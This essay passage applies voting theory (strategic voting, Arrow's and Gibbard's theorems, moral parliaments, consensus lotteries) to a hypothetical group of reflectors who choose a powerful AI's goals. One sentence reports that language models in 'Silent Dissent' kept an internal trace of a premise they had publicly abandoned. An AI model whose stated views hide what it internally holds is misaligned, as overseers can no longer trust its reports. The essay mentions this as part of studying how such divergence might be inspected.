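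So strategic behaviour isn't always harmful, and the reflectors' ability to organize in blocs may help when the blocs would agree about what to do given the facts. It may not help when they would want opposite things. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, imagine a town voting on a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, and tenants want it if it lowers them. Everyone has a hunch about the effect. If the two groups are close enough in size, then under mild assumptions no mechanism has an equilibrium that reliably gives the larger group what it would want if it knew the tax's effect.

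A rough count shows how the smaller group causes this. Suppose 11 landlords honestly report their hunches about whether rents will rise or fall, and hunches are right 70% of the time. On average, about eight landlords will report "up" if rents will rise, and about three will if rents will fall. The nine tenants can hide this difference without knowing the truth. If rents will fall and the tenants all report "up", the total number of "up" reports is about 12. If rents will rise and they all report "down", the total is only about eight. Anyone who sees only the totals therefore can't tell what the landlords know. With 18 landlords and two tenants, the tenants would be too few to hide the difference.

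Some forecasting schemes pay people for accurate statements, but this would be hard to do with reflectors. Han and colleagues point out that these methods require people who don't care how the decision turns out, as well as a way to pay them. Reflectors care a great deal, and little that anyone could offer them would matter as much as what a powerful AI will do. A designer could offer extra votes, but that would give good forecasters more power over questions of value, where their skill gives them no special claim.

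### Whether to ban straw polls

So far, sharing evidence has been good for everybody who wants the right answer. A designer who is more cautious than the reflectors may welcome it less. *Should straw polls be banned?* (Ali and Bohren, 2019) gives the example of a dean who asks a committee of economists whether to hire someone. The economists share the same priorities, but they worry less than the dean about hiring a bad colleague. If they hold a straw poll, they can pool what they know and all make the same recommendation. The dean might want to prevent this by sitting in on their meetings.

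Ali and Bohren proved that the dean gains nothing from banning talk among the members, provided that she can choose the size of the committee, has to use a rule based on the number of votes, and expects the members to vote in whatever way suits them best. Members can coordinate without talking. In a silent committee of three where all must agree, one member may always vote yes while the other two vote according to their evidence. The committee then works as a committee of two, so the dean could have appointed two people in the first place and let them talk.

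In one example, each economist's evidence is right 70% of the time. The committee wants to hire if it is at least 65% sure the candidate is good, and the dean wants to be 80% sure. The dean loses 0.8 from a bad hire and 0.2 from missing a good one.

| Arrangement | Dean's average loss |
|---|---|
| Three members who talk | 0.108 |
| Never hiring anyone | 0.100 |
| Two members who talk | 0.087 |
| Three silent members who vote as the dean would like | 0.079 |

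The last arrangement would justify a ban, but the dean can't bring it about. Each member would have to vote yes independently on about 6.5% of their unfavourable findings, even though all of them would be better off coordinating. Reflectors would have plenty of time to agree on how to vote before any of them gathered evidence, so a designer shouldn't count on them to behave this way.

As an exception to the theorem, banning discussion helps the dean if the committee must have three members, reducing her loss from 0.108 to 0.087. A dean can usually appoint a smaller committee instead, but a designer can't reasonably drop a reflector to make the others more cautious, because the reflectors are there for their values as well as their knowledge.

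Even so, a ban would be a mistake for the 20 reflectors. The model has only two options, both known from the start, and each vote can express everything the voter knows. It therefore leaves out the main reasons to talk, including the chance that somebody will think of m. Ali and Bohren also assume that the committee's members have the same preferences. They note that members with different preferences might not share their information truthfully, which would make it harder for them to work together against the dean.

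The dean's milder option, sitting in on the discussion, also has a drawback. Ali and Bohren cite work by Ronen Gradwohl and Timothy Feddersen in which the person in charge hasn't committed to a decision rule. When committee members know she is listening, they distort what they say, and she does better by staying away. A designer who wants to hear an honest discussion should therefore commit to a decision rule first.

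### What people do in experiments

Real people don't always reason about when they are pivotal, so they may lie less than the theory predicts. Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. They compared groups that could talk before voting with groups that couldn't, and varied the voting rule (simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity) and whether group members had common or conflicting interests.

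Without discussion, results under the three rules differed significantly, in the ways the theory predicted. With discussion, the differences became much smaller, and groups made better decisions in every treatment. Participants generally sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed what they privately knew. This supports Gerardi and Yariv's idea that discussion makes the voting rule less important, and extends it to unanimity, which their theorem doesn't cover. Participants were also much more honest than the theory predicts for people with conflicting interests.

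A later experiment, reported in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, suggests why. Committee members had openly different preferences, and each sent one message before voting. There was little lying overall, but participants seemed to fall into two groups. Most were naive, consistently telling the truth and then tending to vote for whatever most messages supported. The sophisticated participants consistently lied and used the voting strategy that was best for them.

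If ordinary people are honest mainly because they haven't worked out that lying would benefit them, then idealizing them by giving them a thousand years to think removes the main cause of their honesty. Better reasoning will make the reflectors more like the sophisticated minority, unless it also changes what they want.

There are reasons to hope that reflectors would be honest. Participants in an experiment play an abstract game with strangers and go home, while reflectors live with each other for a very long time and can remember who misled them. Some would refuse to lie on principle. Chen reports that Feddersen went on to study how ethically minded voters would affect models of deliberation. A designer could also choose people with a record of honesty. But a reflector who thinks the whole future depends on the vote may find it easy to justify one lie, so it would be better if the designer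 didn't have to rely on anyone's character.

### Inspecting what the reflectors know

If the reflectors are simulations, a designer may be able to check what Mara found without asking her. The simulation's record would include every book she opened and every calculation she ran, and with good enough tools the designer might also read her conclusions.

*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) compares what the person in charge could achieve by seeing everyone's evidence with the best that any mechanism can do when people have to report it themselves. The difference shows how much seeing the evidence directly would be worth. In the paper's example, nine agents each have a piece of evidence for or against a proposal. The agents would adopt it if at least three pieces are favourable, but the person in charge wants at least five.

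If she could see the evidence, she would adopt the proposal whenever at least five pieces were favourable. If she announces this rule and asks for reports instead, an agent with unfavourable evidence will lie. His report changes the decision only when exactly four of the others have favourable evidence, and in that case he already wants the proposal adopted. Whenever the two sides would disagree in this way about some combination of evidence, no mechanism can do as well as letting her see the evidence herself.

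The best mechanism without inspection adopts the proposal if neither too few nor too many agents vote for it. Rejecting a proposal that everybody supports discourages an agent with unfavourable evidence from lying, because his false vote might make the total too high. According to Kattwinkel and Winter, the courts described in the Talmud similarly acquitted a defendant in a death penalty case if the judges unanimously found him guilty. With inspection, a designer would not need to reject a unanimous and well-founded recommendation.

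Inspection also helps Mara's group. Her cautious colleagues would know when all three findings favoured the plan, and would adopt it then. By their own standards, this is better for all three than never adopting it, so they have good reason to agree to inspection before they begin their research. Once Mara has found "reject", she would rather keep it to herself, so the designer should get her consent early.

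Inspection is also a good defence against Ines. A search of her records would show that she had read what happens to the wild places after a century, which a test for lies would have missed. Once other reflectors can demand such a search, Z can also guess that she knows of drawbacks to a if she declines to say whether she does.

Inspection can go wrong in several ways. Whoever searches the records could publish only the findings that suit them, so every bloc should be able to request a search and see the complete results. A reflector who expects a search could avoid reading anything inconvenient, although the record would show which questions she had stopped investigating. And people may think less freely if they know someone can read their half-formed ideas. Limiting searches to what a reflector has observed or calculated, and leaving out passing thoughts, would reduce this problem.

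Reading conclusions from a simulated brain is also harder than reading a list of books. The language models in *Silent Dissent* kept an internal trace of the premise they had publicly abandoned, but the researchers knew which premise to look for. A designer who doesn't know what Mara has discovered may not recognize it.

### Why values are harder to inspect

Once Mara's finding is public, everyone has a reason to change their mind in the same direction. Her colleagues want to know whether the wild places will recover, and her evidence bears on that question whatever she hopes the answer is. They may still disagree about how reliable her methods were, but they can repeat her work.

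If the designer inspects the values of X and Y instead, the inspection may show that neither was lying, and that X does want a and Y does want b. That gives neither bloc a reason to change its position, because X's wish for a isn't evidence that Y is mistaken about b. In the housing tax example, inspecting everybody's hunches would reveal what the tax does to rents, and the larger group could then vote for what it wants, but landlords and tenants would still want different rents.

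Revealing true preferences can destroy a good compromise. Suppose the 20 reflectors will vote between a and b unless all three blocs agree on m, and Y doesn't know how Z would vote. Y values a at 0 and fears it might win, so Y is willing to accept m, which it values at 0.7. Then the designer publishes everyone's utilities. Y sees that Z prefers b to a, so b would win by 11 votes to 9. Y now refuses m and gets b, which it values at 1. X's utility falls from 0.7 to 0, and Z's from 0.5 to 0.4. Publishing Z's true preferences harmed Z, so Z had a reason to hide them even if it had no wish to deceive anyone about the world.

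An inspector also has less to find when examining a reflector's values than when examining her factual findings. Her finding about forests exists as soon as she has made it, but what she would value after another century of thought may not be settled in her brain yet. Even a perfect reading of her present preferences would not let the designer compare their strength with another reflector's.

Many disputes, like the one between X and Z over the wild places, are partly about facts and partly about values. The designer can ask each reflector to write down which facts would change their mind, then open the relevant records. Preferences should stay sealed until the vote so that no bloc can use another's honesty against it before then. A reflector can still misstate their preferences on the ballot.

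## Voting rules and how they are manipulated

Even if all 20 reflectors vote honestly, the result depends on how the group counts the votes. From best to worst, X ranks the options a, m, c, b. Y ranks them b, m, c, a, and Z ranks them c, m, b, a.

Under plurality, each reflector votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time, and an option that beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner. With four options, the Borda count gives an option three points for each reflector who ranks it first, two for second place, one for third and none for last. In score voting, each reflector gives every option a mark from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. A reflector who votes honestly gives each option a mark equal to its utility.

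| Rule | a | b | c | m | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | a |
| Pairwise majority (comparisons won) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | m |
| Borda count (points) | 27 | 25 | 28 | 40 | m |
| Score voting (total marks) | 9 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 13.2 | m |

Option m beats each of the others head to head, as it did when the reflectors ranked the mediator's drafts. Plurality elects a, although a loses to each of the others by 11 to 9. Plurality counts only first choices, so m gets no votes, because it is everybody's second choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a similar example in which the plurality winner is the last choice of 66% of the voters.

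### When reflectors misreport their preferences

Dishonest votes can improve a bad result. Under plurality, Z's members gain by voting for b, which then beats a by 11 to 9 and gives them 0.4 instead of 0. Option m would also beat a by 11 to 9 if Y and Z both voted for it.

Under score voting, dishonest marks can replace a good result with a worse one. Suppose X's members give zero to every option but a. Option a still has 9 points and b has 8.6, but m falls to 6.9 and c to 6.1, so a wins. X's utility rises from 0.7 to 1, and Y and Z get nothing. If Z expects this, it can give b full marks. Option b then wins by 11 to 9, and X gets nothing. X needs to know the other ballots quite accurately before taking that risk, which is another reason to keep preferences sealed until the vote.

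*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes the same problem in AI agents that had to act on several ethical theories at once. When each theory had a budget of votes to use strategically, an action that was not the top choice under any theory could have no chance of winning, even if it seemed the best compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by computing the votes directly from each theory's preferences, rescaled to vary by the same amount for every theory. Their method would elect m if it were applied to the 20 reflectors' true utilities, but a designer would first have to find out what those utilities are.

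Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favorite win by insincerely ranking a close rival last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters. One ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. But if the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the 15th century, advised voters to swear to tell the truth and to strip themselves of all sins before voting.

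No bloc can gain from this trick by acting alone. Since m is everybody's second choice, a bloc gains only if its favourite wins. X can give a at most 27 points, which leaves 93 for the other three options, so at least one of them gets 31 or more and beats a. Y and Z can't raise their favourites' scores enough to win either. Nor can any bloc gain by acting alone under the Schulze method, the ranked voting method that the Habermas Machine can use.

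But X can win a Borda count without lying. The designer let any reflector add options to the ballot, to limit the mediator's power, so X proposes two slightly worse versions of a, which everyone ranks just below a. There are now six options, and first place is worth five points. On X's ballots, a's lead over m grows from one point to three, while on the other ballots m still leads a by two. Option a wins 67 to 62. Pairwise voting and honest score voting don't have this flaw, since m still beats every version of a. A group that lets everyone propose options should therefore avoid the Borda count.

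### Majority cycles and the power to set the agenda

Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose nobody has thought of m yet, and two blocs have slightly different preferences from before, so that X ranks the options a > b > c, Y ranks them b > c > a, and Z ranks them c > a > b. Then a beats b by 13 to 7, b beats c by 16 to 4, and c beats a by 11 to 9. Each option loses to another, even though every reflector has a consistent ranking.

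If the group votes on two of three options first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | a against c | c |
| b against c | b | b against a | a |
| a against c | c | c against b | b |

When majority preferences among three options form a cycle, the option left out of the first vote always wins. With more options, the person setting the agenda can even get the group to choose an option that everyone ranks below another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with three voters, who rank four candidates from best to worst as B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. All three prefer B to D. But if the agenda puts A against B, then A against C, then C against D, D wins.

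Reflectors with thousands of options might want to divide them into shortlists, pick the best from each, and then choose among the winners. Charles Plott called a procedure path independent if the way the options are divided does not affect the final result. Pairwise majority voting fails this test when there is a cycle, so whoever draws up the shortlists has the same kind of power as the chair.

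How often cycles occur depends on how people's preferences vary. If every possible ranking were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. The original 20-reflector case has no cycle, and once m is on the ballot, no order of honest pairwise votes can defeat it. The group can remove the chair's power over the order by comparing all pairs at once and resolving any cycle with a method the group chose before anyone knew the options.

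### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for turning people's rankings into a group ranking could avoid such trouble. He set five conditions:

- The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
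- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are more than two options, no procedure can meet all five.

The cycle helps to explain why. Treat each bloc as one voter. Deciding every pair by majority produces a cycle, so a procedure that avoids cycles must let some bloc overrule the other two on at least one pair. Suppose only X prefers a to c, and the procedure still ranks a above c. By the fourth condition, it must then do so whenever X prefers a to c and the other two blocs prefer c to a, wherever anyone ranks b.

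Suppose that X ranks the options a, c, b, while Y and Z both put c first. The group ranks a above c because X does, and c above b because everyone does. To avoid a cycle, it must rank a above b, even if Y and Z both prefer b to a. X now controls a second pair, and similar steps extend its control to every pair.

Arrow's theorem shows that a designer who doesn't know the reflectors' final preferences has to give up one of the conditions in advance. A group decision can still go well, as it did when the 20 reflectors honestly compared m with the other options. The fourth condition is the easiest to question. The Borda count gives it up, but X's extra versions of a show the problems this can cause.

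Another solution is to collect grades, which carry more information than rankings. If the group ranks options by their median grade, the procedure can meet all five conditions, restated for grades. It also keeps m ahead of b when X lies. The median grade for m is 0.7, and if X gives m zero, the median falls only to 0.5, still above b's 0.4. Exaggeration has less effect here because lowering a grade that is already below the median doesn't change the median.

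This works only if a grade means the same thing to everyone. When people may have very different standards for the same grade, a result much like Arrow's theorem applies again, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reflectors have no natural common standard, since putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 was only a convention. Voters can also manipulate middle grades in some cases, although no bloc can gain by doing so here.

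### Why honest voting can't be guaranteed

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options could win under such a rule, then either the same person always gets their favourite or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

The reason is closely related to Arrow's fourth condition. If a voter's placement of a third option can change which of two others wins, somebody can exploit this, as the voter who moved B to the bottom did. A rule safe from lying would have to make such placements irrelevant, and Arrow's reasoning shows how that leads to a dictator. Grading the options instead of ranking them doesn't avoid the problem. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard's 1973 result also covers rules that don't use rankings.

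Using chance does allow some rules under which nobody ever gains by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples:

- **Random ballot:** Draw one ballot from a hat and choose its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so the voter should put their real favourite first.
- **Random pair:** Draw two options from a hat and let the majority choose between them. A voter can affect only which of those two wins, so lying can only help the one they like less.

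Gibbard proved that every ranking-based voting rule that gives voters no reason to lie is a mixture of rules of two basic kinds. One kind uses a single voter's ballot and ignores the rest, and the other allows only two fixed options to win. More subtle ways of combining ballots let a voter's opinion of one option affect the odds between other options, which the voter can exploit by lying.

The table shows each bloc's expected utility under Gibbard's two examples. A random ballot gives option a a 45% chance of winning, b 35% and c 20%. A random pair gives m a 50% chance, c 33% and b 17%.

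| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| m for certain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random ballot | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Random pair | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Every bloc would rather have m for certain than a random ballot. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, any rule that is safe from lying and never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for another must be a dictatorship. If we require only that a rule never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, the only safe rules are those that draw a voter at random, though not necessarily with equal chances. A random pair fails even this weaker requirement, because the draw might produce two options that everyone ranks below a third.

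A designer can't repair these rules by making them favour m. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result implies that no chance rule that is safe from lying always elects a Condorcet winner. Reducing the role of chance doesn't help either. Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that rules that limit chance in this way are open to manipulation or dictatorial if they also respect unanimous votes. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that if voters may regard two options as equally good, no extension of the random ballot keeps both its efficiency and even a much weaker form of its protection against lying.

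Gibbard called all these mixtures "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. That seems too harsh on the random ballot, which gives Z a fair chance and gives no reflector a reason to lie. But for a decision that may never be repeated, a 45% chance of an outcome worthless to 11 of the 20 reflectors is a large risk to take for honest voting. Proportional chances voting uses the same odds but lets the blocs agree on m before they vote.

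### If discussion brings views onto one line

The theorems assume that people may have any preferences at all. If their preferences follow a simple pattern, better rules become possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing how hot to make their porridge. Papa Bear wants it hot, Mama Bear cold and Baby Bear warm, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences like these are single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, pairwise voting produces no cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins. (An even number of voters can add an imaginary voter with fixed preferences.)

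If the options lie on a line, such as porridge from cold to hot, and the group always picks the middle favourite, nobody can gain by lying about their own. Suppose Papa Bear's favourite is hotter than the middle one. Claiming to want even hotter porridge changes nothing, and claiming to want it cold can only make the porridge colder, which he doesn't want. Some later work found that voters can sometimes manipulate the result when they can submit rankings that don't fit the line, so it would be safer to ask each reflector only for their favourite.

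*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. The data came from nine deliberative polls, in which random samples of the public spent a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked the options on 13 issues before and after the discussions. For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted.

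That share rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on the three with moderate attention, but fell by 0.006 on the three most prominent ones. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. Discussion seems to have helped people agree on what they disagreed about, but they didn't generally agree more about which option was best. By the researchers' measure, agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

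The goals of a powerful AI would be an extremely prominent issue, so the average results for such issues are discouraging. But reflectors would learn far more than people can in a weekend. Participants who finished with more knowledge became more single-peaked on every issue for which the polls measured knowledge, by 0.147 on average, compared with 0.052 for the others. On the three prominent issues, the share rose by 0.081 among the more knowledgeable and fell by 0.106 among the rest. Nobody randomly assigned people to learn more, so knowledge may not have caused the difference. The evidence for the effect of discussion itself is better, because half of the New Haven participants discussed tax sharing first and half second. In both groups, most or all of the increase on that issue came while they were discussing it.

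The 20 reflectors show a more basic limit. Before anyone thinks of m, their preferences fit on the line a, c, b, and the middle choice is c, which gives X only 0.2 and Y only 0.3. When someone thinks of m, it becomes everybody's second choice. On a line, a person's second choice must be next to their favourite, so m would have to be next to a, b and c, but an option on a line has at most two neighbours. The best order now fits only 13 of the 20. Through discussion, the reflectors have found a much better compromise, and this has made their preferences less orderly. A designer who required their preferences to fit on one line to prevent lying would have excluded m.

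### Majorities that contradict themselves

The reflectors might vote on statements instead of ranking options. This would let the AI apply their conclusions to situations they hadn't considered, but it creates another problem. Suppose the blocs hold these views about wild places:

| Statement | X (9) | Y (7) | Z (4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild places matter even if nobody sees them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 11–9 |
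| If they do, the AI should protect them forever | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 13–7 |
| The AI should protect them forever | No | No | Yes | No, 16–4 |

Each bloc is consistent, but the group accepts two statements and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a pattern known as the discursive dilemma. *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List 2011) gives an example of the same pattern with three experts on climate change.

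The group could vote only on the first two statements and accept whatever follows from them. The AI would then protect wild places forever, even though 16 reflectors object. If the group voted only on the third statement, the AI would do the opposite, so whoever chooses the voting method can decide the result. Voting on the first two statements also gives X a reason to lie, because it can block the conclusion by voting against the second statement, which would then have only four supporters. If the group required at least 14 votes to accept or reject anything, it would reject the third statement and leave the first two undecided. This avoids the contradiction but gives the AI little to reason from.

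The example illustrates a general theorem reported by List. When statements are logically connected as these are, a procedure that meets four conditions must make one person a dictator. The conditions are that it accepts any consistent and complete individual views, produces consistent and complete group views, preserves complete agreement, and decides each statement only from people's views on that statement, using the same method for all of them.

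List then asked whether discussion could do better. He modelled it as a process that takes everyone's views and returns a possibly revised set for each person. He kept the four conditions, applying them to each person's revised views, and added another: people's old views must sometimes affect their own new ones. He proved that under these conditions nobody ever changes their mind.

Each person's new views combine everyone's old views, so by the earlier theorem each person must copy the old views of one particular person. If that were someone else, the copier's own old views would never affect their new ones, so everyone must copy themselves.

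Real discussions do change minds, so at least one condition must fail in practice. List suggests that people consider connected statements together, so that a reflector who hears an argument for the third statement can also revise her view of the first two. But this gives people a reason to misrepresent their views on one statement to change what others think about another. For example, X might falsely deny the second statement to make Y and Z doubt the third.

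Reflectors may also have good reason to break the condition that complete agreement be preserved, which List thinks is hard to give up. If all 20 agree about everything and one of them then finds a record that proves them wrong, the agreement should change. The theorem is more worrying later in a discussion, when the reflectors have stopped finding new evidence and are mainly responding to each other's opinions.

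### Copied reflectors and split blocs

Someone who controls a simulation can add votes by copying a reflector. Most voting rules are anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's ballots makes no difference, so a copy's vote counts as much as that of another person with the same opinion. The table shows how many members X would need for a to win if everyone voted honestly and the other blocs stayed the same size.

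| Rule | Members X needs |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 8 (one fewer than it has) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 |
| Borda count, with the original four options | 23 |
| Score voting | 24 |

Three extra copies would therefore give X control of a pairwise vote. Score voting looks much safer, but only if X scores honestly, since X can win without any extra copies by exaggerating its scores. A random ballot has no threshold at which X takes over, and three extra copies raise the chance that a is chosen only from 45% to 52%.

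Extra votes can occasionally harm the people who cast them. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 11 people use plurality followed by a runoff between the top two candidates, and two of them would get a result they prefer if they stayed home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can produce this paradox when there are at least four candidates. The paradox is poor protection against copying, because someone who knew the other votes could check whether extra copies would help before adding them.

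If each reflector has one vote, X gains nothing by splitting into three groups. But the rules might instead give each bloc one vote, to protect small blocs such as Z. X can then claim to be three blocs with slightly different views and take three of the five votes.

The remedy for both tricks is to give each original person a fixed weight before the process begins and divide it among any copies. Two copies of the same reflector would then have half a vote each, even if they later disagreed. Ecoffet and Lehman's similar principle of "proportional say" gives each ethical theory the same voting budget and scales its votes by the probability that the theory is right, so expressing a theory's preferences in larger numbers doesn't give it more influence. For reflectors, the agreed weight would replace that probability.

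With fixed weights, every rule in the table resists manipulation by copying. A unanimity rule resists it even without fixed weights, because one reflector can already block a decision and a hundred copies can do no more. A proportional veto, which lets larger groups block more options, would still need the weights. But no voting rule can correct a biased choice of original people. If the designer picks nine followers of the same teacher, each counts as a separate person with a full vote, although their views may be almost as similar as those of nine copies.

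## The moral parliament: trading votes under a lottery

A random ballot is fair to every bloc, but it leaves the 20 reflectors with a 45% chance of option a when all of them would rather have m for certain. The moral parliament is meant to keep this fairness without the gamble. Its members bargain before they vote, and the prospect of a lottery gives them a reason to reach a deal.

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the moral parliament for a different purpose. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord wanted to know what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. In their model, each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true). The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom imagines someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which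 aims at the greatest total happiness, and 90% in egoism. This person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, which the utilitarian delegates care about most, and otherwise live selfishly. In a parliament of reflectors, the reflectors are the delegates, and their fixed weights replace the credences.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) supplied the missing voting rule. During a bargaining period, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

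One of their reasons for using a lottery is that it stops a bloc with 51% of the seats from ignoring everyone else, as it could under plurality voting. Another is that the lottery encourages compromise. Z's four votes give c a 20% chance of winning, so X and Y have a reason to offer Z a compromise it prefers to a contested vote.

Their third reason is that nobody has to compare stakes across theories. The main rival approach scores each option under every theory, weights the scores by credence and adds them up. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could then determine someone's decisions, even if they thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, such a theory gets only a few delegates. This suits reflectors, who have no common scale of utility, because none of them can gain votes by claiming to care a million times more than the others.

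In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Theories with 40% of her credence permit the pork pie, 50% permit linguine with clams, and only 30% permit lentil curry. They think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. This is a judgment about how the bargaining would go, not a calculation, and it depends on the delegates keeping their deals.

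### Why the 20 reflectors need more than a promise

Suppose all 20 reflectors promise to vote for m. The table shows each bloc's expected utility if everyone keeps the promise, if nobody does, and if one bloc votes for its favourite instead.

| Who votes for m | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Everyone except X | 0.835 | 0.385 | 0.275 |
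| Everyone except Y | 0.455 | 0.805 | 0.465 |
| Everyone except Z | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Each bloc does better by breaking the promise if the others keep it. X, for example, would have a 45% chance of a and a 55% chance of m, which is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.835. Each individual reflector has the same incentive, because each vote carries a 5% chance of deciding the outcome, and moving it from m to a favourite helps the voter whatever the other 19 do. If they all move their votes, they end up in the top row, which is worse for every bloc than m. If only X breaks the promise, Y and Z do worse than if nobody had promised anything.

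A designer can make promises binding by holding the ballots. Anyone who joins a deal hands over a ballot already marked for m and can't take it back. When delegates trade votes between motions that are decided one after another, a delegate who has already received help can refuse to return it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, includes the similar suggestion that delegates sell the votes themselves, so they can't refuse later.

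Binding deals also leave room for free-riding. X and Y would gain by committing to m even without Z, getting 0.60 and 0.62 instead of 0.49 and 0.41. Z would then get 0.60 by voting for c, compared with 0.50 if it joined, so it should decline to sign and wait for the other two to go ahead. Only Z can do this, because no other pair of blocs would both gain from a deal on m that left the third out. To prevent it, X and Y have to make their commitment conditional on Z's.

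### Ballots that make consensus an equilibrium

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) build that condition into the voting rule. Each voter secretly fills in a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot, naming one option on each. If every consensus ballot names the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the option on one randomly drawn fall-back ballot wins.

They give the example of ten people, six of whom prefer the status quo, A, and four of whom prefer B. Everyone likes a third option, C, almost as much as their favourite. If the status quo stays in place when they fail to agree, the six can block C and get A. They have the same incentive if the fall-back is a majority vote. If the fall-back is a lottery, blocking C gives them only a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, so they would rather agree on C.

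The 20 reflectors are in the same position. If X leaves m off its consensus ballots, the group falls back on the lottery, and X gets 0.49 instead of 0.835. Y would fall from 0.70 to 0.41 and Z from 0.50 to 0.34, so they can't profit by holding out either. Heitzig and Simmons prove that if everyone prefers some option to the lottery, agreeing on such an option is an equilibrium, provided that no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none. Even a group of voters who plan together can't gain by abandoning it. Lying on the fall-back ballot doesn't help, for the same reason it doesn't in an ordinary random ballot.

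The reflectors still have to talk before they vote, because if two of them leave m off their consensus ballots, neither can restore the agreement by changing only their own ballot, and the group can get stuck with the lottery. The method is also fragile. If each reflector had an independent 2% chance of filling in the consensus ballot wrongly, the agreement would fail about a third of the time.

Heitzig and Simmons offer a more robust version with a third ballot, on which voters rate every option. Someone draws one consensus ballot at random, and its option wins if every voter rates it at least as highly as the fall-back lottery. If one reflector proposes c by mistake, the group has only a 5% chance of ending up with the lottery. Voters do best to rate options by their true utilities, but they may now have a reason to lie on the fall-back ballot. Naming a more extreme favourite can make the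 lottery look worse to the other voters, so they become readier to accept a compromise.

Both versions let one person block the agreement, which matters a great deal if the group includes a spoiler. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) therefore introduces MaxParC, a method that allows partial agreement. A voter who gives m a rating of 30 promises to approve it if fewer than 30% of voters withhold their approval. Once the approvals are settled, someone draws a ballot at random. Of the options that ballot's voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

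If all 20 reflectors give m a rating of 5, each one's approval depends on everyone else's, and m is certain to win. If X and Y rate it at 21, they will go ahead without Z. This protects them from one stubborn reflector, but it again lets Z get 0.60 by refusing. A rating of 6 would tolerate one dissenter, which seems a reasonable balance for a group of 20, though each member of Z would then want to be the dissenter.

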